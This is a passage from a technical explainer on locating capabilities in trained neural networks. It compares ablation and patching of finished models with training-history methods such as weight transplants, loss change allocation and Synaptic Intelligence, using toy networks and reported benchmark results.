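# Locating capabilities in trained neural networks: disruption of the finished model versus the history of its training

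## Two meanings of "where a capability is"

Locating a capability in a neural network means finding the parts of the network that account for something it can do, such as recalling a date or writing in a requested format. The work belongs mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal computations. It also has a practical motive, since knowing which part of a network stores a false claim or a hazardous skill might let researchers change that part without affecting the rest.

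"Where a capability is" can mean either the parts that the trained network relies on for the capability or the parts that training changed to produce it. These can differ, even in a network with four weights.

Weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Training sets them through many small corrections, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from its weights and each input, so they vary with the input.

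Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the outputs of its attention heads and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) to it. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons, each with one set of weights that detects a pattern in the stream and another that writes a response back into it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this additive structure lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual components. It also describes a rough division of labour, in which attention heads mostly route and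 combine information while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

Language models learn in stages. During pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more targeted set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. At any point during training, developers can save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint.

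Researchers must define a capability before they can locate it, and they usually define it as a score on a stated set of inputs. Barez and colleagues describe the practice as picking a dataset of queries that exercise the capability, then judging a proposed set of components by how much of the model's performance on that dataset it recovers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check. One task is to answer in English capital letters, and the score is the model's accuracy at complying. A model might obey that instruction in English and ignore it in Finnish, so whether it counts as having the capability, and where the capability is located, would depend on which prompts the test included.

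Once the score is fixed, a researcher can ask which components the finished network depends on to earn it, or which components training changed to make it possible. To address the first question, sensitivity-based methods disturb components of the finished network and rank them by how much the behaviour changes. To address the second, provenance-based methods rank components by how training changed them as the network acquired the capability. These methods need at least two sets of weights, from before and after, and sometimes a long series of checkpoints. "Sensitivity-based" and "provenance-based" are descriptive labels, not established terms. Researchers in this area are more likely to speak of causal attribution, activation patching, model diffing or training dynamics.

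Research has favoured the finished network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability typically explains why a model produced a given output on a given input, and neglects the question "why did the model develop this behavior?" Barez and colleagues likewise write that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement counts for less than it would otherwise, but an inventory of methods by a different group points the same way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, sort localising methods into six families:

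- ranking weights or activations by their magnitude;
- measuring the effect of replacing or disabling a component;
- computing gradients, which estimate the effect of a small disturbance;
- probing, which means training a small classifier to read a property out of the activations;
- projecting internal vectors onto the model's vocabulary;
- tracing circuits, the connected subnetworks that carry out a behaviour.

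None of the six definitions requires a checkpoint from before the model had the behaviour, and not all of them are based on sensitivity to disruption. A probe, for example, measures what is present in the activations without disturbing anything. The two families compared here therefore leave out a good part of the field.

A model's training history can reveal things that the finished model does not. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stretch of training in which a language model's performance falls below chance. At that point, the model's tendency to copy a repeated name already does harm, while the suppression mechanism that will later support correct answers is still weak. Suppression becomes important as the model recovers. Putting the mature suppression weights into the early model moved its behaviour only part of the way toward the mature state. A researcher who examined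 only the final checkpoint would find the suppression but could easily miss the period in which copying dominated.

### Other senses of "localisation"

Existing terms for localisation do not follow this distinction. Many of them come from work on factual knowledge, where "localisation" refers to at least three different findings.

*Representational localisation* means that a specified readout, such as a probe, can reliably recover the relevant information from a small number of internal units. *Causal localisation* means that intervening on a small number of units changes the behaviour in a specified way. *Editable localisation* means that updating only a small region of the model's weights can change the behaviour without disturbing much else.

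Evidence for one of these three notions does not establish another. A probe may read out information that the model never uses. An edit may succeed in a region that has no special connection with the original knowledge, because weights in many places can override an answer. To show that a region is the right place to edit, a researcher would have to compare it with other regions of the same size, using the same kind of update and the same tests. For all three notions, the researcher also has to state a size limit, since "a small number of units" might mean ten neurons or ten layers.

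Sensitivity-based methods provide evidence of causal localisation. None of the three notions concerns the history of the weights. When writers on localisation discuss provenance, they generally mean which training examples a behaviour came from, as opposed to where in the network it sits. It is an open question whether a behaviour that comes from a few examples also occupies a few components.

The established term closest to provenance in the weights is *source-level localisation*, from Sun and colleagues. They compare a base model with a further-trained version of it, and look for components whose weights from the further-trained version help restore a target internal state when placed in the base model. They do this because a component can look critical merely by gathering or amplifying signals from earlier components. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *Dynamic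 Weight Grafting*: replacing an activation also overwrites everything that flowed into it, so the experiment does not show whether a component extracts information or passes it along. These concerns motivate a distinction between source components, whose own trained weights supply the information or control that a capability needs, and routing components, which pass on or combine what the sources supply. Sun and colleagues define sources relative to the particular pair of models and the size of the parts they swap, so a different base model could yield different sources.

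Provenance in the weights and provenance in the data are easy to confuse because both concern training. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches a model to write in capitals. The neurons whose weights changed to make this possible are the capability's provenance in the weights. The examples that caused those changes are its provenance in the data, and training-data attribution tries to estimate which examples those were. Biderman and colleagues point out that attribution can address two different questions. One is what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, and the other is how each example affected this particular model in the training run that actually took place. The answers can differ because data seen later in training has more influence on the model, and Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often confuses the two questions.

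### A network with four weights

Consider a network whose output is

y = r × min(1, a + b)

and which has a fourth weight, d, that y does not use. The weights a and b each supply a signal. The function min(1, a + b) adds the signals and caps the total at 1, and r passes the result on. Let y be the score that defines the capability, with 1 for full performance and 0 for none.

Before fine-tuning, r = 1 and the other three weights are 0, so y = 1 × min(1, 0) = 0. Fine-tuning raises both a and b to 1. It leaves r at 1 and moves d to 5 while teaching the network some other skill. Now y = 1 × min(1, 2) = 1.

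A researcher could try to locate the new capability with any of three simple procedures. The first column of results below gives y when the researcher sets one weight of the finished network to zero, a form of ablation. The second gives the size of the weight's change during fine-tuning. The third gives y when the researcher copies that one weight from the finished network into the earlier one, a weight transplant.

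| Weight | Before | After | y after zeroing it | Size of change | y after transplanting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Zeroing identifies only r, the one weight that fine-tuning did not change. Zeroing a or b does not change y, because the other still brings the sum up to the cap. Ranking the weights by how much they changed puts d first, although d has no effect on y. Transplanting identifies a and b, since either alone raises y in the earlier network from 0 to 1.

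The arithmetic is correct in each case. The finished network does depend on r, and fine-tuning did contribute a and b. The size of the change is the weakest of the three guides to the capability, because it shows that training moved a weight but not what the move does. A provenance-based method also has to connect the change to the score, and transplanting is one way to do that.

Zeroing misses a and b because of what philosophers of causation call overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the idea to neural networks and illustrates it with a stock example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle breaks. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it, so a test that removes one thrower at a time shows no effect from either. The paper also describes a neural version very close to the toy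 network, in which two neurons can each raise a third neuron to nearly its full value, and activating both adds little more.

According to Mueller, redundancy is common in trained networks, and researchers have documented self-repair, in which other components compensate within the same forward pass when one is disabled. But as of that paper, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect more often add up, each making its own measurable contribution.

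Some of the disagreement remains even if the causes add up. If an average replaces the cap, so that y = r × (a + b) / 2, zeroing a or b cuts y to 0.5, and both weights appear in the ablation results. Zeroing r still cuts y to 0, so r still ranks first. The sizes of the changes are the same as before, and d's is still the largest. Transplanting a or b alone now gives 0.5. Redundancy therefore explains why a and b disappeared from the ablation results, but not why r and d are prominent. The weight r is prominent because the capability passes through a part that was already in place, and d is prominent because fine-tuning was doing something else at the same time. Both circumstances are common, since fine-tuning always starts from a network that can already do a great deal and rarely teaches exactly one thing.

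### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The toy network also gives exact meanings to three words common in this research. A part is *necessary* for a capability if the capability fails without it. In the capped version, r is necessary. Neither a nor b is necessary alone, but the pair is, because zeroing both gives y = 0.

A part is *sufficient* if adding it to a model that lacks the capability produces it. By this test, a and b are each sufficient. The weight r is not, because the earlier network already had r = 1 and still lacked the capability. Sufficiency depends on the model that receives the part. If r had been 0 before fine-tuning, transplanting a alone would have given 0 × 1 = 0, and the researcher would have had to transplant r too. Barez and colleagues state a stricter version, in which the behaviour must occur when only that part is active. Taken literally, this version rules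 out every individual weight in the toy network, since a needs r to pass its signal on.

Mueller recommends testing a component in both directions, by removing it when it is active and by injecting activity when it is not, and counting it as a cause if either test succeeds. Applied to weights, the rule works well here because it keeps r, a and b and discards d. But it puts r and a on the same list, so anyone who wants to know which is the source and which is the router has to keep the two test results separate.

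*Specificity* is the degree to which disturbing a part harms the target capability but leaves others intact. For example, the other skill could have its own output, z = r × d, which equals 5 in the finished network. Zeroing r reduces both y and z to 0, so r is necessary for both skills but specific to neither. Zeroing a and b together reduces y to 0 but leaves z at 5.

A developer who followed the ablation ranking to remove y and keep z would therefore target r, when the right target is the pair a and b. Ablating one weight at a time would never reveal this pair, because a and b each score zero. Ablating weights two at a time would reveal it, and four weights make only six pairs. But a model with 100,000 neurons has about five billion pairs, and a capability may have more than two redundant sources.

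## What the two kinds of score measure mathematically

Zeroing weights one at a time is easy in a network with four weights. In a model with billions, researchers usually use calculus to estimate the effect of zeroing each weight instead of rerunning the model once per weight. These estimates can rank the weights differently than actually zeroing them would. Scores based on training history also use calculus, and for one widely used history score, the number that the software computes is mostly not the quantity in the formula.

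### Scores from the finished network

Training works by lowering the loss, a number that is high when the network's predictions are poor. To score a capability, a researcher computes the loss L on the inputs that define it. Let θ stand for all the weights of the finished network and θᵢ for one of them. The most direct sensitivity score is the rise in loss after setting that weight to zero:

removal effect of θᵢ = L(θ with θᵢ = 0) − L(θ)

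Setting θᵢ to zero moves it by −θᵢ. A Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's nearby values from its slopes at the current point, gives

removal effect of θᵢ ≈ −gᵢθᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢθᵢ²

The gradient gᵢ is how fast the loss rises as θᵢ increases, and the curvature Hᵢᵢ is how fast gᵢ changes as θᵢ increases. The first term alone is the first-order score, which one backward pass computes for every weight at once. Attribution patching uses the same approximation for activations instead of weights.

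The first-order score works badly on the training data at the end of training. By then the loss has almost no slope in any direction, so gᵢ is close to zero for every weight, including those the network relies on heavily. The curvature term remains, and as Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018) explain in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, high curvature along a weight's direction means that a slight change in the weight raises the loss sharply.

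Curvature is expensive to compute directly, so researchers often substitute the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For weight i, it is

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

The average runs over inputs x and over answers y drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. In other words, the researcher lets the network pick an answer, measures how fast the log-probability of that answer changes with the weight, and squares the result. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, chose this quantity because it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, requires only first derivatives, and cannot be negative. They used it in Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), a method for continual learning, which means teaching one network a series of tasks without erasing the earlier ones. After task A has left the weights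 at θ*, EWC trains on task B with the loss

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The added penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer where Fᵢ is larger, and λ sets the overall strength.

Two researchers who both report "the Fisher" may have computed different things. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five versions. A common one, the empirical Fisher, uses the correct label instead of an answer drawn from the model. Popular software libraries also square the summed gradient of a whole batch of examples. On Split CIFAR-10, a set of five two-class image tasks, EWC reached 84.9% accuracy with the exact calculation, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 83.4% with the batched version. Without protection, accuracy was 69.5%. Any of the versions can therefore identify weights worth protecting, and the choice among them matters much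 less than whether one is used.

Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, split the empirical Fisher, which averages squared gradients, into the variance of the gradient across examples plus the square of its mean. At a minimum of the loss, the mean is zero, so only the variance is left. A weight then scores highly because different examples pull it in different directions. This may be because the weight matters to many predictions, or because the data are noisy.

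Gradients can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing weights that are multiplied together. Suppose a score f is the product of two weights, u = 0.1 and v = 10, so that f = 1. Zeroing either weight takes f to 0. But the gradient is 10 with respect to u and 0.1 with respect to v, so the smaller weight's gradient is 100 times larger, or 10,000 times larger after squaring. These gradients are accurate for small changes, since adding 0.01 to u raises f by 0.1, while adding 0.01 to v raises it by 0.001. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives 1 in both cases, which matches the drop in f when either weight is zeroed. Such products occur throughout a deep network because signals pass through one layer's weights after another's.

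*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) raises a related objection. In a network of ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next does not affect the loss. But it cuts the Fisher scores to a quarter in the doubled layer and quadruples them in the halved one. Ranking weights by how far they moved in training has the same weakness, because rescaling a layer rescales its weight differences.

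Removal effects also need not add up to the total. If f = ab and both weights equal 1, zeroing either weight lowers f by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, although f was only 1. In the four-weight network, the separate effects of a and b added up to too little because of the cap. For the product, the discrepancy comes from an interaction term that involves both weights. EWC discards all such interactions because it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store.

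### Scores from the path of training

Credit does add up if the researcher follows the whole training run. In one small step, the loss changes by approximately the sum, over all weights, of each weight's gradient times the distance it moved. Adding up these products along the entire path gives an exact identity:

L(end) − L(start) = Σᵢ ∫ gᵢ dθᵢ

Each weight's integral is its share of the change in loss. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) uses these shares in an alternative to EWC. Lan and colleagues called them Loss Change Allocation (LCA) and used them to study training itself.

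The same identity works for a score that rises. In the four-weight network, r gets no credit for the rise in y because it never changed, and d gets none because y does not depend on it. All the credit goes to a and b. This is better than ranking by the size of the change, which put d first. But how the credit divides between a and b depends on which rises first. If a does, it brings the sum up to the cap and gets all the credit.

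With a product, the order matters in the opposite way. Let f = ab, and let training take (a, b) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope of f in a's direction is b, and its slope in b's direction is a. If a moves first, b is still 0, so the slope is 0 and a's score is 0. Then b moves while a is 1, so b's score is ∫₀¹ 1 db = 1. If the two move together, each score is ∫₀¹ t dt = ½.

| Route | Credit to a | Credit to b | Final f | Drop in f after zeroing a | Drop in f after zeroing b |
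|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b first, then a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both together | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The finished network is the same in every row, and so is every sensitivity score computed from it. The path integral can give identical networks different scores, so it is unsuitable for describing what the finished network relies on. A historical question, however, seems to require this dependence on the path, because a measure that gave the same answer for all three runs would lose the order of events. Lan and colleagues note that the total change in loss is the same along any path, and they integrate along the one the optimiser took because they want to examine training.

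The harder problem is that this kind of credit leaves out preparation. The path integral credits only the weights that were moving while the score improved. When a moves first it gets no credit, even though b's later movement would have achieved nothing without it. Gradient descent on f alone would not move a first, because f has no slope in a's direction while b is 0. Something else must have moved a, perhaps training on a different skill. In that case the split is informative, because it separates what training on f added, b, from what was already in place.

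The capability still needs the changes to both weights, and a weight transplant shows this whatever route training took. Copying either weight alone into the starting network leaves f at 0, and copying both raises it to 1. First-order weight attribution, which multiplies each weight difference by a gradient from a single point, is less reliable here, because the gradient at the start gives both weights a score of 0 and the gradient at the end gives both a score of 1. Averaging the path integral over the two orders in which the weights could change gives each weight ½, known in game theory as its Shapley value. This average treats the weights equally, but it would be the same whatever route training had taken.

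Lan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the gap between credit and need also appears outside toy examples. They trained small image classifiers and computed the gradient over the full training set at every step, with extra gradients between steps to account for the curvature of the loss. The extra gradients kept the error below 0.3%, whereas without them the shares overstated the total fall in loss by between 75% and more than 4,000%, depending on the network and optimiser.

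In a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, changes to the first and last layers raised the loss on balance over training. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values lowered the final loss, but freezing the first layer did not, because other layers, especially its neighbours, then contributed less to reducing the loss. A layer's share of the change in loss therefore does not reliably predict what would have happened if that layer had not learned.

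Lan and colleagues also reduced the last layer's momentum, an optimiser setting that makes each update depend partly on earlier gradients. The last layer began to help, and its neighbours eventually began to hurt. These runs show that an optimiser setting can shift credit between layers, but they isolate path dependence less cleanly than f = ab does because they produced different final networks.

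The shares also depend on the choice of components. When a and b rise together, each weight gets half the credit, but if a researcher treats "a and b increasing equally" as a single direction, that direction gets all of it. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that splits changes in loss along chosen directions in the low-dimensional space through which training moves the weights. POLCA then groups examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In synthetic arithmetic and English language modelling, it found groups that correspond to interpretable jumps in ability, which the smooth overall loss curve had hidden.

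### What Synaptic Intelligence measures in practice

Zenke and colleagues designed Synaptic Intelligence (SI) to protect old skills, as EWC does, so it turns each weight's share into a measure of sensitivity. It divides the share by the square of the distance the weight moved, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the loss is a bowl in one weight, ½h(θ − θ*)², and training moves the weight a distance d to the bottom. The loss falls by ½hd², and dividing by d² leaves h/2, half the curvature. In this case, the training history gives the same information as measuring the curvature at the end.

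The curvature of real losses varies, and Zenke and colleagues expected no simple relation in general between SI and curvature at the end of training. Yet SI and EWC performed similarly, and Benzing's *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) traced the resemblance to an error in how SI estimates the integral.

The error comes from minibatches, the small random samples of data that training uses at each step. Let g be a weight's true gradient over all the data, and let the minibatch gradient be g + σ, where σ is noise that averages to zero. With a learning rate of 1, the step changes the weight by −(g + σ). To first order, this lowers the loss by g × (g + σ), which averages g². But SI has only the minibatch gradient, so it uses that in place of g and computes (g + σ)², which averages g² plus the average of σ².

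If a weight's true gradient is 1 and the noise is +3 or −3 with equal chance, its minibatch gradient is 4 or −2. The correct products are 1 × 4 = 4 and 1 × (−2) = −2, which average 1. SI instead squares the minibatch gradient, giving 16 and 4, which average 10. A second weight with the same noise and a true gradient of 0 should score 0, but SI gives it 9. The two weights therefore look almost equally important, although only the first helps lower the loss on average.

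Zenke and colleagues had warned that minibatch noise would make SI overestimate importance. Benzing measured this bias and found it was five to six times as large as the unbiased part.

SI is related to the Fisher because of Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average v of squared minibatch gradients and divides every update by √v. Each term in SI's sum is therefore roughly (g + σ)² / √v, as long as noise dominates. Benzing argued that over a training run these terms add up to a total proportional to v / √v, which is √v. Since v approximates the Fisher diagonal, SI approximates the square root of the Fisher. On Permuted-MNIST, a series of ten digit-recognition tasks that each shuffle the pixels differently, the correlation between SI and √v was almost exactly 1. The correlation was weaker on the later tasks of Split CIFAR, a series of six image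 tasks, where SI's penalty was strong. It recovered when Benzing weakened the penalty.

To find out which part of SI does the protecting, Benzing built two variants. The unbiased version takes its gradient estimate from a second, independent minibatch, so the two noise terms cancel on average. The bias-only version multiplies each update by the difference between the two minibatch gradients, which is pure noise. By SI's original reasoning, it should be useless. These are the average accuracies across all tasks after training:

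| Importance score | Permuted-MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| SI, standard | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, unbiased | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| √v from Adam | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

Removing the bias made SI worse, but keeping only the bias did not. Benzing also predicted that larger minibatches would hurt SI, because they average out the noise it relies on. With 2,048 examples per batch, SI's accuracy on Split CIFAR fell to 70.0%, while the accuracy of a score based directly on squared gradients, corrected for batch size, stayed at 74.4%.

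This account does not explain every weight's score. On the first Split CIFAR task, a small fraction of weights had very large scores that came mainly from the true gradient. The unbiased score is also of some use for protection. It reached 96.3% on Permuted-MNIST, compared with about 88% for a penalty that treated all weights alike.

Benzing's result concerns an estimator, so the identity that divides the change in loss among the weights remains exact. LCA avoids this particular bias by computing g over the whole training set. The benchmark also tests sensitivity, since a score does well on it by predicting which weights should be left alone during a later task. A score could describe perfectly which weights had lowered the loss and still do poorly on this benchmark, so the lower accuracy of the unbiased version is no evidence that it is a worse record of training. Benzing suggests using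 the unbiased version to make LCA practical for larger models, since a second minibatch takes much less computation than a pass through all the data.

SI's co-author Zenke still presents the method in terms of the path integral. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) shows that under plain gradient descent each weight's share reduces to a sum of squared gradients, which can be computed locally at each weight during training. This is correct for exact gradients, but Benzing found the noise in this same sum when it is computed from minibatch gradients.

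Peire and colleagues extend the concern from sampling noise to noise in the data. They studied EWC and SI on emotion classification from brain recordings, which vary greatly within and between people. According to their analysis, noisy recordings inflate the importance scores of both methods. Neither method produced a statistically significant improvement over ordinary sequential training on people the network had not yet seen.

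The connection between the Fisher and v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, has held up better. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, replaced the Fisher diagonal with v in six settings, including merging several models into one. It performed about as well as the Fisher in all of them, even though Adam, unlike the Fisher, squares gradients after averaging them over a batch and includes gradients from earlier values of the weights. Adam accumulates v during training, but v estimates how sensitive the finished network is to each weight, so a score can come from the training run without being evidence of provenance.

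## Disabling and replacing parts of a finished network

Gradients only estimate what would happen if part of a network were missing. A researcher can also remove the part and run the network again. The later layers still receive a number in place of the removed part's output, so the researcher has to choose that number, and the choice can determine the result.

### What to put in a component's place

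Suppose that an attention head outputs 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular. Later layers subtract 10 to get a score for the verb, where +1 favours a plural verb and −1 a singular one. If half the sentences are plural, the common forms of ablation have these effects:

| Ablation | Value in place of the head's output | Score, plural subject (normally +1) | Score, singular subject (normally −1) |
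|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Mean | 10, the average | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | its output on a random sentence | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Counterfactual | its output on the same sentence with the other number | −1 | +1 |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | 0 | 0 |

Mean ablation removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, so the model's output favors neither. Zero ablation makes the model classify every subject as singular with ten times its usual confidence, because 0 is far outside the range of values the later layers normally receive. Resampling supplies realistic values that are wrong half the time, and counterfactual ablation reverses every answer.

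*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed the last method in the table, which finds the constant by gradient descent. The constant equals the mean here only because the example is so simple. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a substitute can do harm. It deletes what the component had computed about the current input, and it can also "spoof" the later layers by making them treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in training.

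To measure how much of the harm is spoofing, Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They tested it on indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss 11% as much as zero ablation did, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the older methods therefore came from the substitute value rather than the missing information. The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with the counterfactual ranking was 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

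Disabling one component in any of these ways tests whether it is necessary for a capability. Researchers can also test whether a set of components is sufficient by applying the same substitutes to everything else in the network.

### Copying activations between two runs

Activation patching uses two prompts, a clean one that the model answers correctly and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. The researcher runs the model on both, then repeats one run with a single component's activation copied from the other. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the alternative, before it converts scores into probabilities.

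Counterfactual ablation copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the score drops, the model depended on the clean value. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer. Even if it is, the value is sufficient only in a limited sense, because the rest of the network is still running and may do much of the computation.

A common argument for patching, described in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is that it sets components only to values they would actually take on some input. *MIB* also points out that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the correct name to a random name, which is not quite the same as how it produces the correct name. Good pairs of original and corrupted prompts are also hard to make. *CircuitKIT*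 (2026), a software toolkit, calls this the practical bottleneck that has largely confined such methods to a few standard tasks.

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate factual recall, copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Li and Janson describe the procedure with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The researcher adds random noise to the input numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely. The researcher then restores the clean activation of one component, or of several neighbouring layers, and scores the component by how much of the lost probability returns. A high score means that the clean activation can restore the fact, but it doesn't establish that the model needs that component or that the component is a good place to edit.

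Li and Janson repeated the procedure on GPT-2 XL, but erased the subject with an optimised constant instead of noise. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant cut it to 8.7%. They then restored attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. With noise, no group of layers recovered more than 20.2% of the lost probability. With the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 was 1.7%, down from 7.0% with noise. The method of erasing the subject therefore affected how concentrated recall looked, even though the model and facts were the same.

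Patching needs a separate run for every component, so for large models researchers often turn to attribution patching, the gradient shortcut for activations:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the score

The estimate is poor if the gradient changes between the two activations. Suppose the score is min(1, a), where the activation a is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. The *integrated gradients* variant averages the gradient over several points between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 over half the range and 0 over the rest, so the average is ½ and the estimated change is (0 − 2) × ½ = −1, which is correct.

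### Searching for circuits

Automated circuit discovery looks for a small set of components and connections that together can carry out a task. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, starts with the whole network and goes through the connections one by one, removing each one that barely affects the output. Edge attribution patching scores every connection with the gradient shortcut and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Other methods give each connection an adjustable mask between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept), and train the masks to preserve the model's behaviour with as few connections as possible. Li and Janson's mask method found a circuit of 385 connections for the name task, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar accuracy.

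Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, evaluate circuits with two measures. For *faithfulness*, they replace everything outside the circuit and compute

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything replaced) / (score of the full model − score with everything replaced)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's score, so faithfulness tests sufficiency. *Completeness* uses the same formula, but with the circuit replaced and the rest of the model kept. A completeness of 0 means that the rest of the model achieves nothing without the circuit, so the circuit's components are necessary as a group. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, about 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect on both measures. Arora and colleagues chose these neurons with RelP, an attribution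 method that treats the network's nonlinear steps as linear for the given input and needs only one backward pass.

Both measures depend on the substitute value. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took published circuits, swapped some of their parts to make many variants of the same size, and compared the variants in pairs. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence about a war with a year later than the one in which the war began. On this task, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts in 4.4% of pairs when the score used resampling, and in 53.4% when it used zero ablation.

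Zero ablation was not always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the variants with the published circuit for the name task, zero ablation was wrong on 3.9% of pairs and mean ablation on 33.9%. The test on new prompts used resampling, which probably favours scores that also use it. Even so, the results vary enough that a claim about what a network depends on should specify the inputs and the substitute value as well as the network.

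### How the methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) by Mueller and colleagues compares circuit-finding methods on four tasks: the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It plots faithfulness against circuit size and derives two scores from the curve. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful components may do the task better than the full model.

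These are average CMD scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which Arora and colleagues compiled from the original benchmark results and their own:

| Method | Average CMD |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.10 |
| Edge attribution patching, mean values | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.45 |
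| Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening | 0.59 |
| Random scores | 0.74 |

On average, RelP only ties with ordinary edge attribution patching on the benchmark, although Arora and colleagues call it the best method. Mueller and colleagues ranked integrated gradients over inputs first across all models and both scores. Circuits made of whole components score badly partly because the benchmark counts all of each component's outgoing connections, which makes these circuits large. Counterfactual values have an advantage over mean values because the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to evaluate circuits.

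Exact measurement did not reliably beat the approximations. On the name task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, patching each connection individually gave a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for the gradient shortcut and 0.03 for integrated gradients over inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together.

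*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark's private test set. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) got the highest CPR scores by averaging the scores of three attribution methods and a trained mask. Their CPR averaged 1.83 across three combinations of model and task, compared with 1.59 for integrated gradients over inputs, but both methods had a CMD of 0.03. Another team discarded connections whose effects switched between helpful and harmful when the team resampled the data. This method had a CMD of 0.04 or less on the name task in all four models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, much worse than the 0.09 of ordinary edge attribution patching.

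### Five attention heads and a model's mathematics

Ablation can also locate skills broader than those most benchmark tasks test. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches six Llama and Qwen models for the attention heads behind mathematics, programming, rhyming and swearing. The obvious procedure is to zero each head in turn, select the one whose loss does the most damage, and repeat. Finding five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B this way takes 5,120 evaluations of the model.

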